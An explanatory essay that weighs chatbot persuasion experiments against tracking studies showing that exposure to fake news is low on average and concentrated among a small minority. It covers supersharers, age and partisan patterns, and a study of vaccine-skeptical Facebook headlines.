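# How concentrated misinformation exposure changes estimates of AI persuasion risk

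## What goes into an estimate of persuasion risk

AI persuasion risk is the danger that people will use AI to change others' beliefs, votes or behaviour on a scale that harms society. Most of the concern is about chatbots, which can hold a separate conversation with every user at very little cost. This concern builds on an older one about fake news, which became a public controversy in the United States after the 2016 presidential election. Some researchers run experiments in which participants read a message or talk to a chatbot and then report their opinions. Others run tracking studies, which record what people see and share online.

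Experiments show that AI can be very persuasive, but this is hard to reconcile with research on what people encounter in daily life. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) had chatbots argue that undocumented immigrants should pay in-state college tuition. Support rose by about 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short video of a human advocate. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with champion debaters and professional canvassers, and the AI was more persuasive than both. Yet most people rarely encounter fake news. In *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, a review of the behavioural research, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) cite an estimate that fake news websites make up 0.1% of the American media diet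 when television is included. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for AI persuasion in the real world and reported no evidence of it.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), some participants used a chatbot that slipped arguments about universal basic income into everyday conversations for eight weeks. Their opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations (a unit that compares a change with the normal spread of people's answers). A single, openly persuasive conversation moved other participants from the same pool by 0.36, about ten times as much. The chatbots could persuade people, but the two groups differed in how much persuasion reached them and in what form.

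### What researchers count

Misinformation is false or misleading content, whether or not the person spreading it knows it is false. Tracking studies seldom measure it directly, since nobody can fact-check every post. Most of them count visits or links to fake news sources, which are websites that look like news outlets but lack their editorial checks. *Fake news on Twitter during the 2016 U.S. presidential election* (Grinberg, Joseph and colleagues, 2019), for example, linked 16,442 active Twitter accounts to American voter records and labeled publishers rather than individual stories. This method overcounts misinformation because only part of what an untrustworthy site publishes is false, as Budak and colleagues point out, and undercounts it by missing false articles from reputable outlets.

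An exposure occurs when content appears before a person. Grinberg and colleagues could not observe exposures, so they recorded potential exposures, meaning posts by accounts that a person follows, whether or not the person saw them. Apart from the heaviest sharers and consumers, their panel members averaged 204 potential exposures to fake news sources in the last month of the campaign. If people see 5% of the posts in their feeds, that comes to about ten actual exposures.

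Engagement (likes, shares, comments and other visible reactions) is a worse stand-in. Outsiders can look up engagement figures far more easily than exposure figures, so press coverage tends to treat the most shared posts as the most seen. Budak and colleagues cite a study of Facebook in which fake news sites drew 7.0% of the clicks on links that users had publicly shared at least 100 times, compared with 2.5% in representative data.

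Reach is the number or share of people exposed at least once, regardless of dose. Facebook reported that posts by the Internet Research Agency, a Russian influence operation, reached as many as 126 million Americans before the 2016 election, though those posts made up an estimated 0.004% of what Americans saw in the Facebook news feed. Concentration is the percentage of all exposures, or of all sharing, that a given small percentage of people accounts for. On Twitter in 2016, 1% of the panel had 80% of the exposures to fake news sources. Grinberg and colleagues call these people superconsumers and call the even smaller group responsible for 80% of the sharing supersharers.

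### Receiving and accepting

The usual account of how a message changes an opinion comes from political scientist John Zaller's 1992 book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*. A person must first receive a message, meaning encounter and understand it, and then accept it. Magazinnik's lecture slides, *Microfoundations of Public Opinion*, reproduce the axioms behind each step. Under the reception axiom, the more mental effort people give to an issue, the more likely they are to receive political messages about it. Under the resistance axiom, people tend to resist arguments that conflict with their political leanings, but only to the extent that they know enough to notice the conflict.

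People who are more engaged with politics are more likely to receive a political message, but they are also better equipped to reject one they dislike, so the most change may come from moderately engaged people. For this reason, *The RAS Model*, a test of Zaller's theory on the 1988 Canadian election, examines who was likely to receive the parties' messages on free trade before examining who was likely to accept them.

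In the eight-week experiment, the chatbot did badly both at reaching people with its arguments and at persuading those it reached. Four in ten participants in the persuasion group never encountered an argument about basic income, although Velez and colleagues had chosen the topic because it comes up easily in conversations about jobs and money. Among people who did encounter the arguments, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, calls persuasiveness the easy part and winning someone's attention the difficult one. The experiment supports Simon's point about attention, but it also suggests that a passing remark, even when it reaches someone, persuades much less than an argument that person has sat down to have.

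Twenty years after publishing the theory, Zaller (2012) argued in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* that the core model remains sound but that the original book neglected opinions political leaders cannot easily shape. Zaller also took seriously a finding by the political scientist Gabriel Lenz that partisans repeat their party's line in surveys but give it little weight when they vote. A shift on a survey question may therefore overstate the shift in votes, even when both steps of persuasion have worked.

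### The basic formula

Splitting persuasion into steps makes it possible to estimate it by multiplication:

**opinion change in a population = people × share reached × average effect on those reached × share of the effect that lasts**

When the effect is measured in percentage points, the estimate is a number of people. An effect of 2 points means two more supporters for every hundred people reached.

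Most chatbot experiments measure only the average effect. They use forced exposure, meaning that researchers assign participants, and usually pay them, to read a message or hold a conversation, so the share reached is fixed at 100%. Outside the survey, that share can be tiny. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, advertised a political chatbot on Meta's platforms and offered a dollar to anyone who would talk to it. Of the 8,253 users who saw the advertisement, 73 (under 1%) said at least two things to the chatbot.

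The estimated share of the effect that lasts also depends on the outcome measure, even for the same people and conversations. In the same study, support for in-state tuition rose by about 13 points immediately after the persuasion and was still up about 5 points roughly a month later, so about 38% of the effect remained. On an index that averaged three related questions, the chatbot's effect fell from 0.363 to 0.206 scale points, so 57% remained.

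The average effect of a message depends heavily on who receives it. Someone who already agrees has little room left to move. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people who began a quarter of the way up the range of prior agreement and 3.7 points among those three-quarters of the way up. They attribute the difference partly to this lack of room. The effect also depends on how much attention people pay. Chen and colleagues asked twelve academics and campaign practitioners how much of a persuasive video's effect in a survey would carry over to an unskippable YouTube advertisement. The median answer was 14%, and the answers ranged from 1% to 60%.

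The effect also depends on how often a person receives the message. Each repetition might add less than the one before, because the first few carry most of what is new. Velez and colleagues found that participants whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to persuade them had over twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest chances (1.87 against 0.78 on average) but were no more persuaded. Both doses were very small, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of a fiftieth exposure. By contrast, Budak and colleagues cite research suggesting that even a fleeting effect may require sustained repetition. The question is hard to settle because, according to *New Frontiers in Fighting Misinformation* (2025), researchers have very few tools for measuring a person's prolonged exposure to unreliable information on social media.

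### An invented example

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. Imagine 100,000 voters who together have 100,000 exposures to false posts. Suppose that a person who has had *k* exposures shifts, on average, by 2 × (1 − e^(−k/5)) percentage points towards the false view. The shift grows quickly at first and then levels off, reaching 0.36 points after one exposure, 1.26 after five and 1.96 after twenty, but never exceeding 2. Suppose also that the effect does not fade.

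| How the exposures fall | Voters | Exposures each | Shift (points) | People moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly, on everyone | 100,000 | 1 | 0.363 | 363 |
| Concentrated: the heaviest 1% | 1,000 | 80 | 2.000 | 20 |
| Concentrated: the other 99% | 99,000 | 0.2 | 0.079 | 78 |

The posts move about 363 people if exposures are spread evenly across voters, but about 98 if 1% of voters receive 80% of the exposures. Nearly all of the loss comes from the heavy consumers. After twenty exposures, each of them has shifted 1.96 of the 2 percentage points possible, and the other sixty exposures add less than 0.04. Those extra exposures number 60,000, three-fifths of the campaign's total, and together move less than half of one person.

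The heavy consumers may well have held the false view before the campaign began, as people who seek out such content often do. In that case, their 20 conversions should not be counted, and the total drops to about 78.

(Nobody can have a fifth of an exposure, so the 0.2 in the table is an average. If 20,000 of the lighter consumers have one exposure each and the rest have none, the posts move 73 of them instead of 78. Reach has then fallen from 100% to 21% of voters, while the average effect on those reached has risen only from 0.36 to 0.44 points.)

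Multiplying the number of exposures by the effect of a single exposure gives 363 regardless of how the exposures are distributed. For the concentrated case, this estimate is nearly four times too high because it assumes that every heavy consumer shifts by 29 points.

The comparison depends on the shape of the curve. Suppose instead that the posts have no effect until a person has seen them ten times, then produce the full 2-point shift at once. In that case, spreading the posts evenly moves nobody, while concentrating them moves 20 people, so concentration raises the estimate. The increase is small, though, because a thousand people who can each shift by at most 2 points cannot produce more than 20 converts, whatever the shape of the curve.

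### When concentration raises the risk

These calculations all concern mass persuasion, a shift in the average opinion or vote of a large population. Averages are a poor guide to tail harm, which is harm done by or to the few people with the heaviest exposure, such as violence, harassment or refusal of medical care.

If harm of this sort becomes possible only after 50 or more exposures, nobody in the same electorate is at risk under the even spread, where every voter has had one exposure, but 1,000 people are at risk under the concentrated spread, where each of them has had 80. Concentration therefore raises the estimate of people at risk from zero to 1,000, though it cut the estimate of persuasion by almost three-quarters. People who already believed the false view add nothing to a count of changed minds, but they may be the most likely to act on it.

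The last factor in the formula, the survival rate, also works differently for the most heavily exposed people. Budak and colleagues note that effects on attitudes fade quickly, so harm is less likely to build up in a typical news consumer than in the small minority whose exposure is frequent and intense. Heavy consumers are exposed again before the previous effect has worn off. Applying one survival rate to everybody, whether 38% or 57%, leaves out this buildup.

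Not everyone at risk is harmed. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) classifies 112 cases and finds that 66 had little or no potential to contribute to a specific harm. In 24 of the 66, too few people believed the claim for the feared effect to follow. In a handful of others, people believed the claim but lacked either the ability or the motivation to act. The number of believers matters much more for an election than for an assault, which may need only one believer with a motive.

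Heavy exposure also does not prove that the misinformation caused the harm. Research reviewed by Budak and colleagues found that Americans who watch extremist channels on YouTube are more likely to have expressed hostile sexism and racial resentment beforehand. Some of the thousand would be dangerous even if they had never seen a post, and counting people by exposure alone does not separate them from those whom the posts changed.

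## Who sees and shares fake news, according to tracking studies

Researchers can identify heavily exposed people far more easily than they can measure how the exposure affected them. They use three kinds of records. Some teams match Twitter accounts to voter rolls, which give each account holder's age and party. Others read the Facebook profiles of consenting survey respondents, or ask people to install software that logs the web addresses they visit. Twitter records show what a person posted and what the accounts they follow posted. Facebook profiles show only what the person posted, and browser logs show only what the person opened. Writers sometimes quote a figure for one of these measures as though it described another.

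### What appears in people's feeds

In the 2016 Twitter panel of Grinberg and colleagues, 1% of people, about 164, had 80% of the exposures to fake news. These "superconsumers" followed accounts that posted constantly. The median superconsumer's feed contained almost 4,700 links to political pages a day, compared with 49 for the median panel member.

Feeds of that size distort averages. When Grinberg and colleagues pooled everybody's feeds, 5.0% of the political links led to fake news sources. When they excluded the heaviest users and calculated a percentage for each remaining person, the average was 1.18%. Sites that published almost nothing but fabricated stories supplied 0.7% of the pooled political links. The rest of the 5.0% came from sites with careless or doubtful editorial standards, and seven of those sites supplied more than half of all fake news exposures.

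In every political group, from the extreme left to the extreme right, between 67% and 78% of members had at least one fake news link in their feeds during the four months. According to a University at Buffalo press release about the study, *On Twitter, 'supersharers' spread majority of fake news* (2019), about 1% of users were exposed to 80% of the fake news. That 80% is a share of exposures, not of stories, so it doesn't show that the other 99% missed most of the stories.

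Some concentration is normal because a few people follow far more politics than everyone else, but exposure to fake news is much more concentrated. The 1% of the panel with the most political links of any kind in their feeds accounted for 12% of all exposures to political links and 74% of exposures to fake ones.

The 80% figure is based on potential exposures, but nobody reads 4,700 political links a day. Even if people see only 5% of their feeds, the median superconsumer would see 235 political links a day. If superconsumers saw only 1% of their potential exposures while everyone else saw 5%, they would account for about 44% of what people actually saw. The 1% is hypothetical, but 80% is too high unless superconsumers spend vastly more time on Twitter than other people. Grinberg and colleagues also suspected that many of the heaviest accounts were partly automated, and links shown only to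 software don't reach anyone.

### Who does the sharing

Sharing was even more concentrated. About 16 people, 0.1% of the 2016 panel, posted 80% of the links to fake news sources. The median of these people tweeted 71 times a day, compared with about once every ten days for the median panel member.

Sixteen people are too few to describe with much confidence. Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024), in *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, used a panel forty times larger, with 664,391 registered voters who were active on Twitter between August and November 2020. They found 2,107 supersharers, or 0.3% of the panel. (With so few supersharers in the first study, the difference between 0.1% and 0.3% may be chance.)

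The average supersharer was 58 years old, 17 years older than the average panel member. Women made up 59% of supersharers, compared with 50% of the panel, and registered Republicans made up 64%. Women were overrepresented among Republican supersharers but not among Democratic ones. The University at Buffalo release similarly describes the 2016 supersharers as disproportionately female, Republican and 50 or older. However, Grinberg and colleagues found slightly more fake news in men's feeds than in women's, so the typical heavy viewer and the typical heavy sharer may well be different people.

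Grinberg and colleagues had guessed that supersharers used automation to post so much. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues used a bot-detection tool and manual labeling to estimate that at most 7.1% of supersharers were bots. They also compared posting times, since software can leave irregular patterns, and the apps used to post, but found that neither set supersharers apart from other users. Supersharers did retweet more, with retweets making up three-quarters of the average supersharer's tweets, compared with 60% for the heaviest sharers of ordinary political news and 33% for the panel. The researchers could not rule out more sophisticated automation, but the simplest reading is that these people retweeted manually.

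The average supersharer posted about 16 political links a day, fewer than three of them to fake news sources. The average panel member posted about one fake news link every hundred days.

### How far supersharers reach

Baribi-Bartov and colleagues had complete data on who followed whom for 641,144 people. Of these, 5.2%, or roughly 33,000, followed at least one supersharer. For comparison, they cite an estimate that 3.4% of Americans on Twitter followed a Russian influence campaign account in 2016, and they calculate that the presidential candidates would have needed to spend about $20 million on digital advertising for a similar reach. The advertising comparison may overstate the supersharers' reach, because a follower may never see a given post.

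Fake news sources supplied 4.11% of the political news available to the average follower of a supersharer, compared with 1.66% for the average panel member. But supersharers accounted for only 24.4% of the fake news available to their followers, and they were the sole source of it for 11.3% of followers. Among the tenth of the panel with the most fake news in their feeds, only 22.1% followed a supersharer.

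These figures are compatible with the 80%, which is a percentage of the fake news links that panel members posted. A person's feed also contains posts from accounts outside the panel, such as those of organizations, public figures and voters whom the researchers never matched. Some of those unmatched voters are presumably supersharers too, so supersharers probably contribute more than a quarter. It is still wrong to conclude that 0.3% of users are responsible for 80% of the fake news people see.

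Grinberg and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources made up 5.0% of the political links in panel members' Twitter feeds in 2016 and 6.7% of the political links they shared. In their review, Budak and colleagues mistakenly give 6.7% as the figure for links seen, though they warn against confusing seeing with sharing.

Fake news sharing is also concentrated on Facebook, though less than on Twitter. Guess, Nagler and Tucker (2019), in *Less than you think*, linked a survey to the Facebook profiles of 1,191 Americans and looked for links to fake news sites from the 2016 campaign. Most participants shared many links, but only 8.5% shared any to these sites. Of those 101 people, 63 did so only once. Thirteen people, 1.1% of the sample, shared five or more, and based on the published counts, they accounted for between about half and 70% of all such shares. The study may understate the concentration,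 because a sample of this size would usually contain only one or two people from the top 0.1%, and half of the Facebook users in the survey declined to open their profiles.

### What people click on, from 2016 to 2024

Browser logs allow the best comparison over time, because researchers have used them at three presidential elections. Moore, Dahlke and Hancock (2023), in *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2020 US election*, collected 7.5 million website visits from 1,151 American adults between four weeks before the vote and one week after. They followed the approach of an earlier study of 2016 so that they could compare the two elections.

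| | 2016 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who visited an untrustworthy site | 44.3% | 26.2% |
| Adults aged 65 and over who did | 56.2% | 37.4% |
| Trump supporters who did | 59.5% | 36.2% |
| Supporters of the Democratic candidate who did | 37.1% | 17.8% |
| Visits per person who visited at all | 32.1 | 22.8 |
| Average time on such sites (seconds) | 64.2 | 38.6 |
| Visits that followed a visit to Facebook | 15.1% | 5.6% |

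Multiplying reach by visits per person reached gives about 14 visits per American adult in 2016 and 6 in 2020. The number fell even though the 2020 list of untrustworthy sites was more than three times as long, which should have raised the count.

People may have seen less of this material, or they may only have clicked on less of it. Moore and colleagues found evidence against two explanations for the decline. Visits to mainstream news sites held steady, so people had not lost interest in news. Nor had they become keener on checking facts, since the percentage who visited a fact-checking site fell by about half. But the software recorded only browser activity, so it missed anything in an app such as TikTok or WhatsApp. It also missed false headlines that people read on Facebook without clicking, because the feed's address stays the same as the user scrolls. The tracking may also have ended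 too early, since Baribi-Bartov and colleagues found that sharing rose after the 2020 election, mostly because of fraud allegations, whereas it had not risen after the 2016 election.

*Exposure to (AI-Generated) Untrustworthy Websites in the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election*, a study of 1,069 adults, reports that reach fell again in 2024, while the people who did visit such sites visited more often. Reach was about 16%, according to *Trends in the Exposure to Untrustworthy Websites* (Bruns, 2026), notes on a conference talk by Ross Dahlke, one of the 2020 researchers. At that reach, visitors would have had to average about 37 visits each, up from 22.8 in 2020, for total visits to match that year's. Older people and Republicans remained more likely to visit, but by smaller margins than before. In Verasight's 2025 poll of 1,000 people, *A slim majority think more Americans visited untrustworthy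 sites*, 56% thought reach had grown since 2020 and 8% thought it had shrunk.

There is less evidence about Twitter, now X, under Elon Musk's ownership. In *Declining information quality under new platform governance*, Özturan, Quintana-Mathé and colleagues (2025) scored the reliability, from 0 to 100, of the news sites that a panel of 1.6 million American voters linked to. The average had been rising by about a third of a point a month. It dropped by 1.45 points when Musk took over in October 2022, then fell by a little over a third of a point a month. Links to low-quality sites fell by 23%, while links to better sites fell by 28%. If low-quality sites started with a tenth of all links, their share would rise to about 10.6%.

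That change in sharing is small, and Özturan and colleagues had no data on what users saw. They lost access to new data in May 2023, when X changed its policies, and they did not examine whether a few users still accounted for most of the sharing. The detailed findings on supersharers therefore describe the platform in 2020, when it had a different owner, different rules and partly different users.

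### The same pattern in other content

Exposure to unreliable health content, like exposure to political fake news, is concentrated in a small group of people. For *Exposure to low-credibility online health content is limited* (2026), Lyons, King and colleagues tracked the browsing and YouTube viewing of 1,059 Americans for about four weeks in late 2023. Unreliable content made up about 3% of visits to health websites and 10% of views of health videos. The 10% of users with the most exposure accounted for 77% of the total. Budak and colleagues collect other examples of concentrated exposure.

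| Content | Period | What researchers counted | Group | Its portion | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news sources on Twitter | 2016 | Potential exposures | 1% | 80% | Grinberg and colleagues |
| Fake news sources on Twitter | 2016 | Shares | 0.1% | 80% | Grinberg and colleagues |
| Fake news sources on Twitter | 2020 | Shares | 0.3% | 80% | Baribi-Bartov and colleagues |
| Russian influence accounts on Twitter | 2016 | Exposures | 1% | 70% | Budak and colleagues |
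| Vaccine-skeptical content | 2016–2019 | Consumption | Under 1% | 85% | Budak and colleagues |
| Extremist YouTube channels | 2020 | Exposures | 6.3% | 80% | Budak and colleagues |
| Unreliable health content | 2023 | Visits and views | 10% | 77% | Lyons and colleagues |

The groups range from 0.1% to 10% of the people studied, so "a tiny minority" can mean very different things. Some of the variation comes from differences in method, such as study length. Someone who opens a dubious health site twice a year will usually be counted as a non-visitor in a four-week study, so short studies underestimate how many people ever visit.

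The Russian accounts were a deliberate influence campaign. In the study that Budak and colleagues cite, 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposures to the accounts' posts, and 10% accounted for 98%. Exposure was much higher among Republicans, and the researchers found no association between exposure and changes in attitudes or voting. The study was not an experiment, so it cannot rule out an effect. But if the campaign aimed to win over undecided voters, it was poorly targeted, because most exposures went to a small group that probably included few of them.

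Budak and colleagues conclude from this research that exposure is low on average and concentrated in a narrow fringe with strong motives for seeking the content out. Many data sets, with different lists of sites and different denominators, support the finding that exposure is low and concentrated. The evidence about motive is weaker because tracking records show what people did but not why.

### Why older people

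Older people tend to see and share more fake news. On Facebook, Guess and colleagues found that people over 65 shared nearly seven times as many fake news links as the youngest adults, after allowing for ideology, education and the total number of links they posted. With another list of fake news sites, the ratio was between three and four. In the 2020 browser logs, people aged 65 and over were 2.1 times as likely as people under 30 to have visited an untrustworthy site. The health study also found an age gap after allowing for how much people browsed.

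One explanation is that people now in their sixties and beyond may never have learned to judge whether online news is trustworthy, as Guess and colleagues suggested. Consistent with this, *A digital media literacy intervention for older adults* reports that training improved older people's resilience to fake news. But if older people lacked this skill, they should be worse at spotting false headlines. The communication researcher Ben Lyons analyzed survey experiments with about 10,000 people and found that those over 60 were about as skeptical of false headlines as younger people. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Why are older adults more likely to share misinformation online?* (2026), Lyons also found that older people know less about how the internet works but more about how journalists produce news.

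Another possible explanation is cognitive change, especially in memory. People tend to believe a claim more if they have seen it before, and those who forget where it came from are less protected against this effect. In *Older Americans are more vulnerable to prior exposure effects in news evaluation* (2023), repetition swayed older people more, but the size of the effect suggested that other causes, such as hostility to the opposing party, may matter more. Lyons found that the habit of stopping to think before answering becomes more common with age, but that it helps older people less than younger people to tell true news from false.

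Lyons et al. (2024) attribute the age gap more to politics than to digital skill. Older people are more interested in politics, more firmly attached to a party, and more inclined to believe news that suits their side. Lyons et al. also note that older people are drawn to hyperpartisan news, which is heavily slanted but not necessarily false. Studies that label whole sites cannot separate the slanted articles from the false ones, so part of the age gap may come from a preference for partisan commentary.

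This account also explains why older people are good at spotting false news in surveys but do badly online. Suppose a survey shows ten false headlines, five favoring each party. A Republican who rejects anything that favors Democrats gets five right without considering whether they are true. Online, most dubious content leans right, so the same habit filters out very little of it. In *Misinformation and the Aging American*, Lyons (2026) adds that older people have smaller and more like-minded networks, which encourage them to share falsehoods that fit their views.

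If this is right, the age gap should be mostly a gap among Republicans. According to Bruns (2026), in *Older Republicans Appear More Discerning on False Information*, Lyons reported this pattern at a conference in June 2026. But when Grinberg and colleagues analyzed each political group separately in Twitter data from 2016, they found that older people had more fake news in their feeds in every group, including on the left. Perhaps age matters in every group but has a larger effect on the right, where the supply of fake news is larger, though the published results don't settle this.

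Researchers cannot yet separate the effect of being old from the effect of belonging to a particular generation, because everyone over 65 in a single election study is both. Comparing the three elections offers a rough test. If the exposure gap exists because today's older adults came late to the internet, it should shrink as more experienced users turn 65. In the browser logs, the gap between the oldest and youngest adults grew from 1.6 times in 2016 to 2.1 times in 2020, then narrowed in 2024. These changes don't show a clear trend, and the narrowing may have more to do with young adults, who have become comparatively more exposed, according to Bruns's notes on Dahlke's talk.

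### Why the right

Party differences are about as consistent across studies as age differences. In the 2016 Twitter panel, 16.3% of people on the right got at least 5% of their political links from fake news sources, compared with 2.5% on the left. On Facebook, 18.1% of Republicans and 3.5% of Democrats had shared a fake news link, though these were only 38 and 17 people. Independents shared about as many fake news links on average as Republicans did.

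The simplest explanation is that most fake news in 2016 favored Trump, and people share what they agree with. Grinberg and colleagues tested whether conservatives were also more willing to share it by measuring how often people shared links from politically congenial sources that had appeared in their feeds. Liberals and conservatives shared these links at about the same rate, and links to fake sources were shared no more often than links to real ones. Conservatives may therefore have shared more fake news because more of it appeared in their feeds. But Twitter users in 2016 largely chose whom to follow, so a preference for such content could have affected what appeared there. Guess and colleagues had no record of what was in people's Facebook feeds, so they could not separate exposure from willingness to share.

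Some evidence suggests that people seek out fake news. Greene, Pisharody and colleagues (2024), in *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search*, analyzed roughly 14 billion pages of search results and found that people reached unreliable sites mainly by searching for them by name. Interest in politics also matters. In the Twitter panel, people with ten times as many political links in their feeds had about twenty times as many fake ones, and this held in all five political groups.

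People who see the most fake news usually see a great deal of real news too. Even on the extreme right, an average of 72% of the political links in people's feeds came from a cluster of mainstream national outlets. This real news gives them more information they could use to dispute the fake news.

The left's misinformation may also be harder to count. Moore and colleagues point out that it might circulate more as memes, images and plain posts, which these studies miss because they contain no link to an untrustworthy site. If so, the studies overstate the party gap. A shift to those formats could also explain some of the decline in liberal visits between 2016 and 2020, which made up most of the overall decline. Among the tenth of Americans with the most conservative news diets, 85.2% visited an untrustworthy site in 2016, and that share did not fall significantly by 2020.

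These findings are a poor basis for profiling the people who see or share fake news. In 2020, more than 60% of Trump supporters and more than 60% of people over 65 visited no untrustworthy sites. In Moore and colleagues' analysis, candidate preference, age, education, sex, race, and political interest and knowledge together explained only about a tenth of the variation in who visited one. Even less is known about motives. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues do not know whether supersharers are activists, people who mean to deceive, or people who don't realize that what they share is unreliable. They also did not measure whether followers' opinions changed.

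### Outside the United States

Nearly all of these figures come from the United States. Budak and colleagues cite one comparison of the United States, Britain, France and Germany, in which untrustworthy sites made up between 0.1% and 4.4% of web traffic from 2017 to 2021. They expect exposure to be concentrated everywhere, but say researchers still need to test this.

They also expect the overall level to be higher outside the United States and Western Europe, where people may have fewer reliable outlets and platforms do less to remove false content. In 2020, Facebook spent 3.2 million hours finding, labeling and removing false or misleading content, only 13% of them on countries other than the United States. If that work helps keep American exposure low, the American numbers are a poor guide to countries that receive little of it.

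## Misleading content that tracking studies leave out

Whether exposure to misinformation is rare depends on what researchers count. Most teams count links to websites listed as unreliable and don't read the articles, so they include some true stories and miss misleading ones in national newspapers.

### What a list of websites can show

The overcounting can be large. In the 2016 Twitter panel, sites that published almost only fabricated stories supplied about a seventh of the links that Grinberg and colleagues counted as fake news. The rest led to sites with lax standards, which presumably published some true stories. Researchers can avoid the problem by listing false stories instead of sites, but then they can count only stories that fact-checkers have had time to examine.

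Undercounting is harder to correct. Mainstream outlets sometimes publish misleading stories, and their audiences are far larger than those of fringe sites. Politicians make false claims in speeches, interviews and posts that contain no link. According to *Measuring exposure to misinformation from political elites on Twitter*, earlier research concentrated on articles from unreliable sites and paid less attention to campaigns by public figures, such as Republican politicians' claims of widespread fraud in the 2020 election. Tracking studies also miss false captions on photographs and anything people send in encrypted chats. In *Misinformed about misinformation*, Pasquetto, Lim and Bradshaw (2024) mention these chats as a place where misinformation spreads without any algorithm.

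Estimates of misinformation exposure are already small, so undercounting could distort them by much more than overcounting. If fake news websites make up 0.1% of the American media diet, one misleading item in every thousand elsewhere would match them. Most of that diet is presumably entertainment. If only a tenth of it were news, one in every hundred news items would have to be misleading to match them.

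### Vaccine stories on Facebook

Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand tested how much these omissions matter for one subject, COVID-19 vaccines, in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (*Science*, May 2024). They defined a story's impact as a combination of how many people see it and how much it changes their minds. Watts also co-wrote the review by Budak and colleagues, so the two papers do not come from rival research groups.

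The researchers began with two survey experiments, which VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation* describes. In the first, 8,603 Americans said how willing they were to take a vaccine, saw either a neutral post or one of 40 items that fact-checkers had debunked, and answered again. Seeing one debunked item lowered willingness by an average of 1.5 percentage points. The drop did not differ significantly by age, party or initial willingness, but it varied widely between items.

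In the second experiment, 10,122 people went through the same procedure with 90 widely shared articles about vaccines. Other participants rated the headlines for how surprising, plausible, familiar and politically slanted they were, and for how strongly they suggested that the vaccine was harmful. Only the suggestion of harm consistently predicted how much a headline lowered vaccination intentions. After the researchers controlled for it, neither whether a headline was false nor whether it came from a mainstream or low-quality site made a significant difference.

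The researchers then examined 13,206 vaccine links from the first three months of 2021 that Facebook users had publicly shared more than 100 times. They could not test every headline, so they predicted each one's effect using ratings from members of the public and language-processing software, as MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) explains. They weighted each predicted effect by the number of views. The table gives the results, including the exact estimates from CIDRAP's report on the study.

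| | Links that fact-checkers flagged | Skeptical links without a flag |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.7 million | Hundreds of millions |
| Effect of one view | Larger | Smaller |
| Change in vaccination intentions per US Facebook user | −0.05 points | −2.28 points |

The unflagged stories lowered vaccination intentions about 46 times as much as the flagged ones. Vaccine links had 2.7 billion views, roughly 12 for each of Facebook's 233 million American users, while flagged links had one view for every 27 users.

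The most viewed link was a Chicago Tribune story whose headline began "A healthy doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID vaccine". It had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links together. The article said the cause of death was uncertain, but according to Walsh's *Study shows impact of misleading headlines from mainstream news*, more than 90% of people browsing social media read only the headline. The Tribune story reached over a fifth of American Facebook users, while all the flagged links combined could have reached at most 4%.

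### How well the estimate holds up

The ratio of 46 is more reliable than the 2.28-point estimate. Participants in the experiments had to look at the headline and reported their intentions moments later, whereas people scrolling through a feed may barely notice it. The experts whom Chen and colleagues consulted guessed that 14% of a video's survey effect would carry over to an online advertisement. If the same were true of headlines, the unflagged stories would have lowered intentions by about 0.3 points and the flagged ones by less than 0.01. The ratio would still be 46 because both effects would shrink by the same proportion.

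Allen, Watts and Rand estimate that about 3 million more Americans would have been vaccinated if Facebook users had not seen this content. Reducing that estimate to 14% of its size gives about 400,000. A modest effect would be consistent with *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, an American Psychological Association consensus statement, which concludes from several experiments that misinformation has a small average effect on intentions.

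Weighting by views also counts a person's tenth discouraging headline as equally persuasive as the first. In *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions*, an experiment with nearly 1,500 people, several exposures to vaccine headlines changed intentions no more than one did. The anti-vaccine headlines did not lower intentions at all, however, so the experiment is a weak test of whether repeated exposure adds to the harm. If repeats add nothing, only people who saw the Tribune headline were affected, and it lowered their intentions by 1 point, the average loss across all users would be about 0.24 points, still almost five times the figure for flagged content.

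In a doctoral thesis, *Essays on Understanding and Combating Misinformation at Scale* (2024), Allen describes the unflagged stories as factually accurate, but the absence of a flag shows only that no fact-checker had marked the link. Low-credibility sites had 5.1% of all views, or about 138 million, and some of their stories may have been false but unchecked. These sites cannot account for most of the effect, though. Unflagged skeptical stories were less persuasive per view than flagged ones yet had 46 times the impact, so they must have had more than 400 million views, of which at most a third could have come from low-credibility sites.

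The harder objection is that the 2.28 points include more than the effect of misinformation. *Reviewing New Science on Social Media, Misinformation, and Partisan Assortment* (Iyer, 2024) explains that the researchers narrowed the calculation to links that discouraged vaccination. Those links could include an accurate, carefully written report of a real side effect. The Tribune's headline, for example, was literally true. Preventing the whole loss would have required hiding news that people had good reason to want.

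The low figure for flagged links partly reflects moderation, because Facebook deliberately showed them to fewer people. Without that moderation they might have done more harm, but their audience would have had to grow 46-fold to match the harm from unflagged links.

### Why reach matters more than falsehood

A false story about microchips in vaccines may be very persuasive to the few people who see it, while a true story about a rare death is less persuasive but may reach tens of millions. In the Facebook data, differences in reach mattered far more than differences in persuasiveness. Someone trying to reduce vaccine hesitancy as much as possible would therefore look first at the most viewed stories, including those from respectable outlets.

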